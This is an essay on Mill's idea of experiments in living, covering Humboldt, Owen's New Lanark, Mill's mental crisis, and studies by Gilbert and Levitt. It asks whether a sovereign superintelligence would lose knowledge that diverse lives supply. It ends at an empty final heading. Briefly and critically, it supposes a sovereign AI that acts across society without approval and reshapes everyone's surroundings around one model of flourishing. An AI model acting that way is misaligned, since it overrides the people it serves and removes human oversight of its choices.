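# Experiments in living and what a superintelligence could learn from diverse ways of life

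## What is an experiment in living?

An experiment in living is a way of life that people adopt and whose results they and others can judge. Examples include a commune that pools its income, a marriage in which the partners keep separate houses, and a decision to give up paid work at forty. The idea comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that nobody yet knows well enough which lives are good, that people find out partly by trying, and that a society therefore gains from letting its members live differently. An artificial intelligence far more capable than any human might one day arrange society around a single account of the good life. Whether Mill's argument implies that people would lose knowledge as a result depends on exactly what he claimed.

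In the central passage, Mill writes of "experiments of living". Later writers prefer "experiments in living", a phrase Mill uses a chapter later when he voices the argument of an imagined opponent. The opponent claims that nobody wants to stop such experiments, only to suppress vices that experience has already condemned.

### Mill's passage, claim by claim

The passage comes near the start of the third chapter. Mill has just defended free speech, and he now extends that defence to conduct that does not injure others.

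Mill's argument starts from human fallibility. People who distrust their own judgment, he says, usually rely on "the world", by which they mean their own party, church or class. Which world they rely on is an accident, since the causes that make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. Intelligent and well-meaning people can err too. Mill's favourite example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the best and most enlightened ruler of his age, and who persecuted Christianity because he sincerely believed it would dissolve society. One objection is that governments also levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgment, and nobody thinks they should therefore stop. Mill replies that trusting a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from trusting it in order to forbid such attempts. Applied to conduct, this means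 that a custom earns its authority only where people are free to depart from it.

Mill also claims that most human truths are half-truths, and that two rival doctrines more often share the truth between them than one is simply right. In the eighteenth century, he says, the admirers of civilisation were nearer the truth than Rousseau, who attacked it, but Rousseau recognised truths they missed, such as the worth of a simple life. If ways of life are like doctrines in this respect, a worse one may contain a good that the best one lacks, and that good would be lost if we ranked them and kept only the winner.

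On this account, the reason diversity is useful could cease to apply. Mill calls diversity a good "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing all sides of a question, a stage he put at "an incalculable distance". He wrote that fewer and fewer doctrines will remain in dispute as mankind improve, and that human well-being can almost be measured by the number and weight of the settled ones. He regretted that people stop thinking actively about truths nobody contests, and hoped that teachers would invent some substitute for a real opponent.

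The last claim is that the worth of ways of life should be "proved practically", by whoever cares to try them. Mill gives part of the reason in the chapter on speech, where he says that people correct their mistakes by discussion and experience together. They need discussion to work out what their experience shows, because few facts are self-explanatory. They also need experience to understand what they are discussing, most of all when the subject is how to live. Everyone can recite the proverbs, but most people learn what they mean only when something painful happens to them. So in an experiment in living, somebody leads the life, and then people argue about how it went.

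Mill still gives weight to tradition. Customs record earlier trials, and he counts them as "presumptive evidence". This evidence can fail in two ways. Earlier generations may have had too narrow an experience or misread it, or they may have read it correctly for people unlike the person now deciding. A trial can therefore show that a new practice is better for people in general, or that a certain life suits a certain kind of person. Mill relies heavily on the second kind of finding. He doubts that a life is easier to fit than a coat, which fits a man only if it is made to his measure or he has a warehouse to choose from.

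Mill thought that only a few people ever make experiments that would improve on established practice if others copied them. Most experiments will therefore fail as candidates for general adoption, so the argument works only if the rare success spreads widely enough and lasts long enough to outweigh the failures.

Mill's historical evidence is weak. He credits Europe's progress entirely to its "plurality of paths" and uses China as a warning, claiming that it stood still for thousands of years after its sages gave it an excellent set of customs and it taught them to everyone very efficiently. But during those millennia Buddhism spread through China, the Chinese invented printing, and the state was repeatedly remade. Mill still offers a useful hypothesis, that a very good model of life, taught very well, can keep a society from finding a better one.

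### Two arguments that Mill runs together

Mill makes a different point in the chapter's title, where he calls individuality one of the *elements* of well-being. He means that choosing one's own life is part of what makes it good, whatever anyone learns from it. He says that judgment and moral preference, like muscles, grow only with use. He asks what a person's worth as a human being would be if others guided them safely along "some good path" without any exercise of choice, and he plainly thinks it would be less.

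After saying that individuality is the same thing as human development, Mill says he could end the argument there. He continues only because some readers do not care for liberty and need to be told what they could gain from other people having it. His first suggestion is that "they might possibly learn something from them."

The two arguments give different answers when the person in charge is very good at the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* illustrates this with censors like the philosopher-kings of Plato's *Republic*, who know enough to suppress all false opinions and no true ones. Defending free speech as the best route to true belief provides no objection to these censors, because it counts only against incompetent censorship. A defence based on people's need to reason for themselves still applies. The entry finds the same gap in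 Mill's case against paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. His claim that rulers will misjudge what is good for their subjects is no objection to rulers who judge it correctly.

The argument from knowledge is the subject here. It is the more vulnerable of the two, since a sufficiently capable ruler might seem to make it obsolete. It also requires fewer assumptions, because someone who sees no value in individuality and only wants people's lives to go well still has a reason to care how anyone finds out which lives go well.

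### Humboldt's two conditions

Mill took the other argument largely from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman who wrote a treatise on the limits of the state in 1791–92. Humboldt held it back because he expected trouble with the censors, and the full text came out only in 1852, long after his death. An English translation followed in 1854, and Mill took his motto from it, a sentence on the importance of human development "in its richest diversity".

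Humboldt held that the purpose of a human life is the fullest and most harmonious development of a person's powers, which requires both freedom and what he called a variety of situations. In *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, excerpted by the Online Library of Liberty, he writes that freedom is not enough because even the most self-reliant person is "thwarted and hindered in his development by uniformity of position". He adds that one kind of oppression places no restriction on anybody and works by shaping people's surroundings. Mill thought this was happening in England. Without any law requiring it, people of different ranks and trades had come to read the same things, go to the same places and hope for the same things. He blamed the growing power of public opinion, along with education, railways and commerce, which he otherwise welcomed.

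Humboldt was writing about growth, and the emphasis on evidence comes much more from Mill. Still, Humboldt's second condition applies to evidence too. If everyone's circumstances are alike, free people will mostly make the same choices, and there will be little to compare.

Mill claimed no originality for these ideas. In his *Autobiography*, which opens *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume I*, he names other forerunners, among them the American Josiah Warren, who had started a village on the principle of "the Sovereignty of the Individual". He also says that the whole way of thinking in *On Liberty* was emphatically that of his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, who died before its publication. He expects people to need the book most after unsettled times have passed, because during those times they listen to new ideas anyway. Later, he says, the majority adopts a new doctrine, builds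 institutions around it, and teaches it to the next generation without the reasoning that led to it. By then the doctrine can constrain people as much as the creed it replaced.

### Owen's village

Some social experiments, such as the manufacturer Robert Owen's at New Lanark, are not experiments in Mill's sense. Around 1800, Owen took over the management of New Lanark, a cotton-mill village in Scotland, and set out to remake the people who lived there. His essay collection *A New View of Society* (1813–16) starts from the principle that those with influence can give "any general character, from the best to the worst" to any community if they apply the right means. In an address to fellow factory owners, he compares workers to "living machines", describes them as "entirely at your mercy", and reports that money spent on improving them was already returning more than fifty per cent.

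At Robert Owen's mills in New Lanark, a wooden block called the "silent monitor" hung above each worker's machine. Its colour showed the previous day's conduct: white for excellent, yellow for good, blue for indifferent, black for bad. Overseers copied the results into "books of character". The Open University's course *Robert Owen and New Lanark* describes these devices alongside reforms that plainly helped people. Owen built better housing, sold decent food and fuel at fair prices, stopped employing children under ten, and kept paying wages when an American embargo halted the mills. New Lanark's *Introducing Robert Owen* quotes him calling the project "the most important experiment for the happiness of the human race" yet begun anywhere.

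Owen's village was orderly and very profitable, which gave some evidence that well-treated workers produce more. It gave much less evidence about whether life there was good for the villagers. Little testimony from the workers survives, and according to the Open University course, Owen probably exaggerated how bad things had been before him. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, adds that Owen published neither data nor procedures, and that Owen saw the experiment as a test of his own principles. Owen went on to declare those principles valid for "all times, persons, and circumstances", but one village under one manager cannot support such a general claim.

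A planner has some advantages as an experimenter. Owen could hold conditions steady and change them deliberately, whereas people who choose an unusual life are themselves unusual, so their success may be weak evidence of how others would fare. But Owen chose the life, ran it, defined success and reported the outcome, and the villagers had no recognised part in any of this. Mill's remark that human nature is "not a machine to be built after a model" can be read as an answer to Owen, and Schliesser suggests reading *On Liberty* partly as an attack on the spirit of Owen's early work. Mill also had personal reasons to dislike such schemes. His father had drilled him from infancy in the principles of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, and Mill, unlike the villagers, was able to publish his own account of the breakdown that later put those principles to the test.

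### One model, applied everywhere

To judge how a life has gone, people need a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a human life go well. Philosophers usually sort these views into three families. The oldest holds that only pleasure and the absence of pain count in the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depended mainly on its intensity and duration. Mill added quality, holding that one pleasure is higher than another if people who have experienced both would not give it up for any amount of the other. Critics reply that on a pure pleasure theory, a lifetime of pleasant illusion would count as a perfect life, which seems wrong to most people.

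Desire theories say that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, usually provided those wants are well informed. This allows for differences between people, but it has trouble with adaptive preferences, which are shaped by the limits of a person's situation, such as contentment with deprivation. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge, friendship, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list and how much weight each item gets. The theories can disagree sharply about the same life. A lawyer who leaves her firm for a silent religious order may have less pleasure than before but exactly what she wants, and her life would rate lower on a list that gives family and career a high place.

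People get by without settling what a good life is, but an AI system that optimizes for human well-being needs some way to score outcomes. Its *model of flourishing* is the account of a good life it uses to score them. In the simplest design, if M(w) is the model's score for a possible world w, the system picks the action a with the highest expected score, E[M(w) | a]. The model might be a crude measure of pleasure or a subtle list with thousands of entries, and the system might have learned it from human behaviour without anyone writing it down.

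A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. A *sovereign* is an AI that acts on its own judgment across society without needing approval for each decision. A sovereign superintelligence with a single model of flourishing would be in something like Owen's position, but without his limits. New Lanark was one village, and people moved constantly between it and the old town up the hill, so they could at least compare the two. A sovereign superintelligence could shape schooling, work, medicine, housing and the advice people receive everywhere at once. It could easily oppress people through their surroundings, as Humboldt described, without forbidding anything. It might also be kinder and much better informed than Owen.

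Mill defends experiments in living on the grounds that human minds are limited, and he considers diversity useful only until mankind are much more capable of recognising all sides of the truth. He was thinking of mankind's own slow improvement, and it did not occur to him that people might build a mind with that capability. Would such a mind meet his condition, so that the experiments could stop? Or would it still need people to lead different lives before there was anything for it to recognise?

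## How can living a certain way test an idea of the good?

People who live by a theory of the good can learn whether the life makes them lonely and whether they can keep it up. It is less clear whether these facts count for or against the theory. A man can learn from a bathroom scale that he weighs ninety kilos, but not that he ought to weigh less. If experiments in living are similar, people can learn the consequences of a way of life from them without gaining any reason to change their conception of the good.

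In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that living by a conception of the good can also test it. Her main example is Mill's breakdown and recovery.

### Mill's breakdown as a test

Mill's father, James, taught him Bentham's theory that pleasures differ only in amount. James Mill combined it with the psychological theory that people love one thing and hate another because upbringing and experience have attached pleasant or painful ideas to them. Education, he concluded, should attach pleasure to whatever benefits mankind. As *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* points out, this makes the link between a pleasure and its object arbitrary. A teacher could have attached the young Mill's happiness to a quite different project.

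For several years the training worked. In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalls wanting to be "a reformer of the world" and congratulating himself on having a goal so distant that he could never fully achieve it. Then, in the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once, and realised that he would not. He had expected to find all his happiness in pursuing that goal, and it no longer attracted him. He kept working out of habit, enjoyed nothing, and doubted that he could bear it for more than a year.

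Mill's education offered no cure. He still believed that sympathy with other people was the surest source of happiness, but believing this did not make him feel sympathy. Drawing on his father's psychology, he reasoned that analysis separates ideas that only training has joined, and that he had learned to analyse before his attachments were strong enough to survive it. He saw no way out, because a mind as analytic as his seemed unable to form new attachments.

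About six months later he began to recover anyway. He happened to read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy whose father has just died resolves to be everything to his family. Mill wept, and stopped believing that all feeling was dead in him. In 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems he called "a medicine for my state of mind". They gave him a quiet pleasure that analysis did not wear away. He came to think that people need to cultivate their feelings as much as their intellect, and that they become happy only by aiming at something other than their own happiness.

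Mill had also worried about whether people would still enjoy life if the reformers succeeded and everyone were free and comfortable, with nothing left to struggle against. Nobody had ever lived in the condition he and his friends were working towards. Wordsworth's poetry reassured him because the pleasures he found in it did not depend on having anything to put right.

Anderson treats the episode as a valid test, which Bentham's theory failed. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, she says that a conception of the good must give a person a way of understanding herself that is "personally compelling" and that can explain and resolve her predicament. By "compelling" she means that it motivates the person enough that she can act on it, rather than merely agree with it, and by "explain" that it accounts for both the crisis and the recovery.

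Bentham's theory does badly on each count. Mill could no longer act on it with any conviction, and a theory that recognises only amounts of pleasure cannot explain why reading Wordsworth met a need that years of useful work had not. Anderson thinks that explaining this takes ideas such as dignity and beauty. She treats these ideas much as physicists treat electrons, which nobody sees but which physicists accept because theories that include them make sense of what people do see. Similarly, a conception of the good that includes dignity is worth accepting if it makes better sense of how lives go. She also argues that a theory without any such ideas is self-effacing, meaning that people guided by it alone will not flourish.

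A life counts against a conception of the good when a person has everything the conception requires, lives by it sincerely, finds that something has gone badly wrong, and can make sense of it only by borrowing ideas from a rival. Unhappiness alone is not enough, because a hermit expects bleak stretches, and a follower of Bentham who goes bankrupt can blame the bankruptcy. The conception must also be open to such a failure. If the leaders of a sect tell every miserable member that their faith was too weak, no life can count against the doctrine.

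The result of an experiment in living therefore includes more than an observer could record. In the winter of 1826–27 Mill wrote and delivered several speeches to his debating society, and he later remembered almost nothing about them. An observer would have seen a productive young man. The observer's record matters because it shows who stayed, who fell ill and what work got done, but the result also includes the verdict of the people who lived the life, with reasons that others can dispute. *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living* (Muldoon, 2015) applies the idea to whole groups, which discover by trying how different people can live together. Here too, as Schliesser explains, it matters how the group survives, not only whether it does.

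### Judges who know both

More than thirty years after the crisis, Mill proposed a general procedure for comparing goods in *Utilitarianism*. To find out which of two pleasures is more valuable, he says to ask people who know both and can enjoy both. They must set aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer one. If all or almost all of them prefer the same pleasure, it is the better one, and if they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought there was no other way to settle the question, because even with pains, only people who have felt both can say which is worse. Gibbs (1986) traces the argument to Plato's *Republic*, where the wise are the authorities on pleasure because only they have tried every kind.

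Mill applies the procedure to "modes of existence" as well as to single pleasures, so it can also be used to judge experiments in living. To compare a commune with a private household, you would ask people who have lived in both which they would go back to.

One of the procedure's weak points is Mill's demand that the judges refuse to trade the higher pleasure for any amount of the lower. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, adapts a counterexample from Anderson that compares a life full of books but without dessert to one with slightly fewer books and plenty of dessert. Most people who enjoy both would choose the second life, although books are supposed to be the higher pleasure. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility*, concludes that Mill allows trade-offs between quality and quantity, as when people choose wine. Beaumont prefers to apply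 the strict test to whole modes of existence. A reader might swap a few books for dessert but still refuse to give up the ability to read for any amount of dessert. Beaumont's version is more useful for experiments in living because it compares what different kinds of life make possible and ignores small adjustments within them.

Judges can also compare only the options they have experienced. Crisp (1997) would choose the taste of a good cappuccino over any amount of scratching an itch, and reading philosophy over any amount of cappuccino, so the cappuccino is a higher or lower pleasure depending on what it is compared with. Each new way of life therefore needs judges who have lived it, because former lawyers who joined a religious order and prefer it to law can't tell us how it compares with farming.

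Mill has to say who qualifies as a judge, because plenty of people who once loved poetry settle for easier amusements. He replies that they did not choose the lower pleasure over the higher, because by then they had lost the capacity for the higher. He calls this capacity "a very tender plant", which most jobs and most company kill. This may well be true of many people, but it is dangerous as a general rule because it lets Mill disqualify anyone who disagrees with him. He needs some way to tell whether people still have the capacity without looking at what they prefer. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, compares a competent judge to a painter who can tell zinc white from flake white when other people cannot. This suggests testing whether someone still notices what is going on in a poem, though a person might notice all of it and still prefer an easier amusement.

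Whole lives are also hard to compare from experience. Mill says that Socrates knows both sides of the comparison with the fool, but Socrates has presumably never been a fool. At best, a person leads one kind of life and then another, and the first has already changed them by the time they begin the second. Some changes, such as becoming a parent, alter the preferences the person would use to judge the two lives.

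The majority rule is hard to square with Mill's own view that different lives suit different people. Mill persuaded his friend Roebuck, who loved action and struggle, to read Wordsworth, but Roebuck still preferred Byron. Mill had read all of Byron's poetry at the lowest point of his depression, and it made him feel worse. Both men knew both poets and disagreed, apparently because of temperament. A vote among a hundred such readers would hide the most useful finding, that each poet suits a certain kind of reader. Mill half admits this when he calls Wordsworth the poet of "unpoetical natures".

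### Can experience choose an end?

A reader commenting on Schliesser's essay objected that trial and error can settle only questions about means. On this view, we can test whether paternalism or autonomy makes people happier, but the result helps only if we have already agreed that happiness is the goal, and we can't settle that by testing.

Mill's own account seems to support the objection. He writes that he never wavered in his conviction that happiness is the goal of life. On this telling, he changed only his view of how to reach it, concluding that he should cultivate his feelings and aim at something other than happiness.

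Before the crisis, Mill counted only the amount of pleasure in a life, but later he also counted the quality of that pleasure. He kept the word "happiness" but changed much of what he meant by it. According to Beaumont, Anderson thinks "quality" must refer to something other than pleasure, so Mill had stopped being a hedonist without admitting it. Crisp thinks Mill could remain a hedonist by accepting as a basic fact that the nature of some pleasures adds to their value. Either way, Mill now ranked lives differently from Bentham and would have chosen differently between them.

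Clark considers the possibility that Mill's desires simply changed, as when people lose a sweet tooth and come to like olives without discovering anything about the good. Clark replies that Mill experienced the change as a liberation from his father's control and a discovery of needs that his education had neglected. This reply has some weight, but not much, because people who join sects also talk of liberation and discovery.

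The American philosopher John Dewey had a more general answer. He denied that people first settle on an end and then look for the means, as the objection assumes they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. Once she works out what getting to the lake involves, she no longer wants to go, so learning about the means has changed her end. Dewey thought that value judgments in general work like predictions, roughly "try it, you'll like it", and that people test them by acting on them. He regarded an ideal of life as the same sort of hypothesis.

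One could reply that the woman gave up the lake only because she cared more about not getting hurt, and that nothing on the walk tested that preference. Dewey accepted this. He thought deliberation always stops somewhere, at what he called "the brute act of holding something dear". But she can later question what she now takes for granted. If she grows so careful that she hardly goes out, she may start to wonder whether safety deserves so much weight. She can eventually question any of her ends, though never all of them at once.

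How far this answers the objection depends on what value is. Realists hold that some lives are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the ends that people arrive at after living are evidence about the good, but only as reliable as people's ability to detect the good. Clark likens that ability to a trained sense. On his view, experienced judges are better placed to see that poetry is better, but their preference does not make it better. Nobody can check this sense against an independent reading, as one can check a thermometer in boiling water. It is somewhat reassuring if people from very different backgrounds try a life and reach the same verdict, but they may all share a human bias. Some goods might also have no effect on experience. If deception is bad for people, a man whose friends secretly despise him is worse off than he thinks, but he cannot tell this from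 his experience unless he discovers the deception. So for the realist, Dewey has shown that ends can change in response to experience, but not that they change for the better.

Anti-realists hold that what is good for people depends on what they value or would value under suitable conditions. If so, a well-conducted revision cannot miss some further fact about the good, and the objection is much weaker. Dewey is closer to this view, since he rejected any standard of value outside human practice. But anti-realists cannot accept every revision as sound, because a skilled indoctrinator could change what a woman values so that she sincerely endorses the change. They therefore have to say which revisions are sound, perhaps those that come from better information and some acquaintance with the alternatives. That is also a value judgment, and other people may dispute it. Because people value different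 things, anti-realists also have less reason to expect that Mill's discovery holds for anyone else.

Dewey's reply defeats the claim that experience cannot test our ends at all, but it does not show that experience can test them alone. People have to rely on some of their values to learn about the others, and someone who starts with bad enough values may never learn to correct them. If experience could only compare means, the designers of an AI system could settle the model of flourishing first and let the system learn everything else. But if living also changes people's minds about what counts as success, a model settled in advance will lack the corrections they would have made.

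### Contentment as evidence

Asking people whether they are satisfied with their lives is the easiest way to find out how those lives are going, but their answers may reflect adaptive preferences. A girl who grows up in a village without a secondary school may never want to attend one, so her contentment is weak evidence of what schooling is worth.

Mill saw much of this problem. He distinguished happiness from contentment, and remarked that a being with few capacities for enjoyment has the best chance of satisfying them all. He also thought that people often take up inferior pleasures because those are the only ones available or the only ones they can still enjoy.

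Mill's own youth shows how satisfaction can mislead when it comes from training rather than deprivation. At nineteen, he would have told an interviewer that he was certain of a happy life, but a year later he was in despair. His answer would have mainly reflected how well his father had taught him.

Mill later thought that attachments formed by praise and blame would last only if they became practically unbreakable before the pupil learned to analyse them. His father had not managed this, so the theory eventually met a test that it could fail. Yet in *Utilitarianism* Mill recommends that education and public opinion establish an "indissoluble association" in everyone's mind between their own happiness and the good of the whole. If a society succeeded in this, its members might be very happy, but others could learn little from their saying so, because they would say so whether or not the life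 was a good one. People's approval provides less evidence about a ruler's conception of the good the more thoroughly that ruler has shaped what they want.

Satisfaction is still some evidence of a good life when people have had alternatives. If a school opens and the girl's cousins attend and would not go back to their old life, their earlier contentment was probably adaptation. If most of them try it for a year and then choose to return, that contentment starts to look better informed. This is Mill's test by competent judges, with the added requirement that the judges were free to choose either life.

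However, the idea of adaptive preference is easy to abuse. An outsider who dislikes convents can dismiss everything a contented nun says by claiming that the convent made her think it. But every preference has some cause. Mill's ideal of natural beauty came from an early trip to the Pyrenees, and that doesn't discredit his love of mountains. To justify dismissing the nun's testimony, the outsider needs evidence that her contentment depends on not knowing about other ways of life or not being able to take them up. Many nuns were familiar with other ways of life before they entered.

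### One man, no control

Mill is also a single case, and nobody knows what would have happened to him without Wordsworth. He describes his state at first as "a dull state of nerves, such as everybody is occasionally liable to", and low moods often lift with time. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* mentions the possibility that some underlying condition turned Mill against Bentham's ideas and that he supplied the philosophical explanation later. Kinzer's *J.S. Mill Revisited* (2007) lists the causes and nature of the crisis among the controversial questions in Mill studies.

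Mill's recovery has too many possible causes. His first relief came before he read Wordsworth, from a scene in Marmontel about the death of a father, which may have affected him for reasons that had more to do with his own father than with Bentham. Several relapses followed, and he credits the countryside with ending one of the longest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some of the credit to his new friendships with the writers Thomas Carlyle and Samuel Coleridge, and Clark gives perhaps the largest share to Harriet Taylor.

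Mill makes some comparisons within his own life. Reading Wordsworth helped him, while reading Byron had not. He thought Walter Scott described scenery better than Wordsworth, so the scenery alone could not explain why Wordsworth helped. But he read Byron at his lowest point and Wordsworth two years into the episode, when he was already much better. He says he had looked into Wordsworth's *The Excursion* a few years earlier and found little in it. The two poets may therefore have affected him differently partly because his condition had improved between 1826 and 1828.

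Mill's testimony is also open to doubt. A draft of the *Autobiography* dates from 1853–54, more than twenty-five years after the crisis, when Mill had long held the views that the story supports. *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* describes the book as notoriously guarded and reports that Mill cut passages that gave emotional colour to his relationship with his father. These doubts don't justify ignoring him. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* warns that the accounts of people with mental illness are often at risk of being drowned out by more "authoritative" ones. Mill was the only person who could say what that winter was like, though he had no comparable advantage in knowing what caused it.

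The problem of causes exposes a gap in Anderson's criterion. Suppose a man breaks down and joins a sect whose members tell him that a demon was responsible. Their company greatly comforts him, and he recovers. He finds the doctrine compelling, it accounts for his crisis, and as far as he can tell it cured him, but in fact the company did. So an explanation has to be true as well as satisfying, and he cannot establish its truth by examining his own feelings more closely. He would need to know how people fare with only the company or only the doctrine.

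A single life can still refute some claims. Mill's misery is good evidence against the idea that training a clever child to find happiness in the public good will make that happiness last. It is much weaker evidence that poetry is the remedy, or that everybody needs a remedy. To support those claims, other people would have to try similar lives, some without poetry. They would also need a way to learn from one another's results, which is harder than learning from their own.

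## Can people learn from lives they have not led?

Suppose a nurse is thinking of joining a commune that pools its income, and she asks a man who lived there for three years what it was like. His answer will help her only if he remembers those years fairly well and describes them honestly. She also has to understand what he means, and be enough like him that what happened to him would probably happen to her. Mill's argument depends on people learning from each other in this way reasonably often, because a rare successful experiment does little good unless other people hear about it and copy it.

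The nurse could also skip the interview, read the commune's rules and imagine herself living there. Psychologists have compared the two methods, though on a much smaller matter.

### A stranger's report or one's own imagination

Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, ran two experiments with undergraduates. In the first, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some based their prediction on a description of the man, and others only on how much another woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, but before the date, each woman received the information she had lacked. The women who had relied on the stranger's report made errors about half as large as those who had relied on the description, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*.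 In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, and their predictions were again more accurate when they knew only how somebody else had reacted.

Participants and independent judges had expected the description to be the better guide. The magazine Discover reports that 84 per cent of the women still preferred a description for predicting how a future date with a different man would go.

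The dating experiment was small, with 33 women and eight men. One woman presumably had to meet each man first to supply a report, which would leave the 25 predictions that Gilbert and his colleagues count. A speed date is also about the easiest case for learning from others, because the stranger was a fellow student who had just done the same thing with the same man. The commune, by contrast, may have changed since the nurse's informant left, and three years there involve much more than whether he enjoyed himself.

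Still, there are good reasons to expect people to imagine other lives badly, including life in a commune. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe an "impact bias", in which people overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to an event. They concentrate on the event and forget how much else will be going on. The nurse pictures shared suppers and long meetings but leaves out the night shifts and bad knee she would still have. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happens to them and recover, especially when it is bad. The man who lived in the commune has already been through all this, including the parts that neither of them would have thought to imagine.

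The speed-dating result shows that people neglect the results of what others have already tried, not that they try too few things themselves. If they listened more, fewer people would need to try each way of life, though somebody would still have to go first. The impact bias bears more directly on whether people try things. A person who expects a failed experiment to make them miserable for years, when they would in fact recover in months, will turn down some risks worth taking.

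### Honest witnesses who are wrong

The women in the dating study rated their dates while the experience was fresh. Gilbert told Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) that this matters because people misremember how happy they were. The magazine advises anyone considering a cruise to ask a passenger who has just come off the boat. This advice is harder to apply to a way of life, because a member who joined last month can describe how the days feel but not how it ends, while someone who left ten years ago knows how it ended but has probably forgotten the days. The nurse should talk to both, though a diary kept at the time would be better still.

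Pride and regret also distort reports. A founder who put his savings into a commune has a reason to call it a success, and a member who left after a quarrel has a reason to call it a fraud. These are also the people most likely to write a book about it. Members who drifted away because they were a little bored are rarely asked about their experience.

Wilson and Gilbert mention a less obvious distortion. Because people don't foresee their own resilience, they tend to credit somebody or something else when they recover. A widow joins the commune, feels better within a year, and tells everyone that the commune saved her. She is sincere, and her memory may be perfect, but she might have recovered just as fast at home. A listener who takes her word for it may therefore credit the commune wrongly too. Mill had the same difficulty working out what had cured him.

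Even a perfect witness can't put everything into words. A newcomer could learn from the commune's rules that members divide the chores at a meeting every Monday, but not how the woman who chairs the meeting can tell that somebody is about to walk out. The woman might be unable to explain it herself. Another group could copy the rules, fail, and wrongly conclude that the way of life doesn't work. People mostly pick up such skills by working next to someone who has them. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about the practical knowledge scattered through an economy. So if the last people who practise a way of life give it up, a good written account may not be enough to revive it.

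### Tossing a coin over a job

The nurse's other problem is that she and the man she is asking are different people. A shy person and a sociable one can lead quite different lives in the same commune, and two people can have the same experience there and disagree about what it was worth. A stranger's report helped in the dating study because the women agreed well enough about which men were good company. Where reactions vary more from person to person, one stranger's report is less useful.

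Asking many members instead of one would average out some of these differences, but all of them would still have chosen to join. If they turn out happier than their old neighbours, the commune may have made them happy, or it may attract people who were going to be happy anyway. In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt found a way round this for some ordinary decisions, using a website where people who could not make up their minds let a coin decide (Levitt 2020, *Heads or Tails*). They chose a question, such as whether to quit a job, leave a partner or grow a beard. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later, along with friends whom some of them had named to check on them.

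A surprising number did as the coin told them. At two months, heads had raised the share of people who made the change by 25 percentage points. For the decisions that outside raters classed as important, the figure was 11 points. Levitt could then estimate what the change did for people by comparing everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they went on to do:

effect of changing = (E[H | heads] − E[H | tails]) / (E[A | heads] − E[A | tails])

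Here H is happiness on a ten-point scale, and A is 1 for a person who made the change and 0 for one who did not. Chance decided who got heads, so the two groups should start out alike. If the coin affects people's happiness only through what they do, the difference between the groups comes entirely from the people it swayed. Dividing that difference by their share gives their average gain. For important decisions, that gain was 2.15 points after six months, with a standard error of 0.65. Less important changes had no measurable effect.

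Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big decisions. If people judged these decisions well, those who were close to indifferent should have done about equally well whether or not they made a change. There was also some sign of delay, as participants had made fewer changes after two months than they had predicted but had caught up by six months.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Since the coin swayed only about one person in nine on important decisions, a gain of 2.15 points means that the whole heads group was about a quarter of a point happier than the tails group. The formula multiplies that gap, and any bias in it, by nine. A woman told to stay in a job she hates might feel worse for having been told, and the formula would count her annoyance as a benefit of quitting. People who obeyed the coin may also have been more likely to reply. In Levitt's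 2016 working paper, also called *Heads or Tails*, about 86 per cent of participants whose friends said they had obeyed the coin answered the two-month survey, against about 80 per cent of those whose friends said they had not. The estimated gain from quitting a job is implausibly large, at 5.2 points, more than half the length of the scale, with a standard error of 2.3.

Levitt calls the participants highly unusual. They were mostly young, male, well educated and already fans of his work, and they were willing to let a coin toss decide whether to leave a partner. That willingness limits the finding but also makes it useful to people facing similar decisions. Levitt points out that forcing 500 randomly chosen couples to divorce would show the average effect of divorce, which wouldn't help a couple who are undecided about divorcing. His estimate applies to people who are undecided. *Randomised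 experiment*, from 80,000 Hours, concludes that someone genuinely unsure whether to quit a job or break up probably should, but the finding supports this advice only for people who are genuinely unsure.

The study gives weaker support to the idea that people experiment too little with how they live. Of the important decisions, only quitting a job and breaking up showed a clear gain in happiness at six months when analyzed separately, and both involve leaving something. The estimate for going back to school was almost exactly zero, and the one for having a child was slightly negative, though both were too imprecise to rule out much. All these options were also familiar, and anyone considering one could ask friends who had tried it. The average result of trying a way of life that nobody has led could easily be worse than making no change, as Mill would have expected.

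Levitt's method may be more useful than his result for Mill's argument. A commune with more applicants than places could draw lots, and researchers could then follow both the winners and the losers. Nobody would have to live there against their will, and because everyone in the comparison had applied, researchers could separate the commune's effect from differences between people who apply and people who don't.

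### Muldoon's experimenting society

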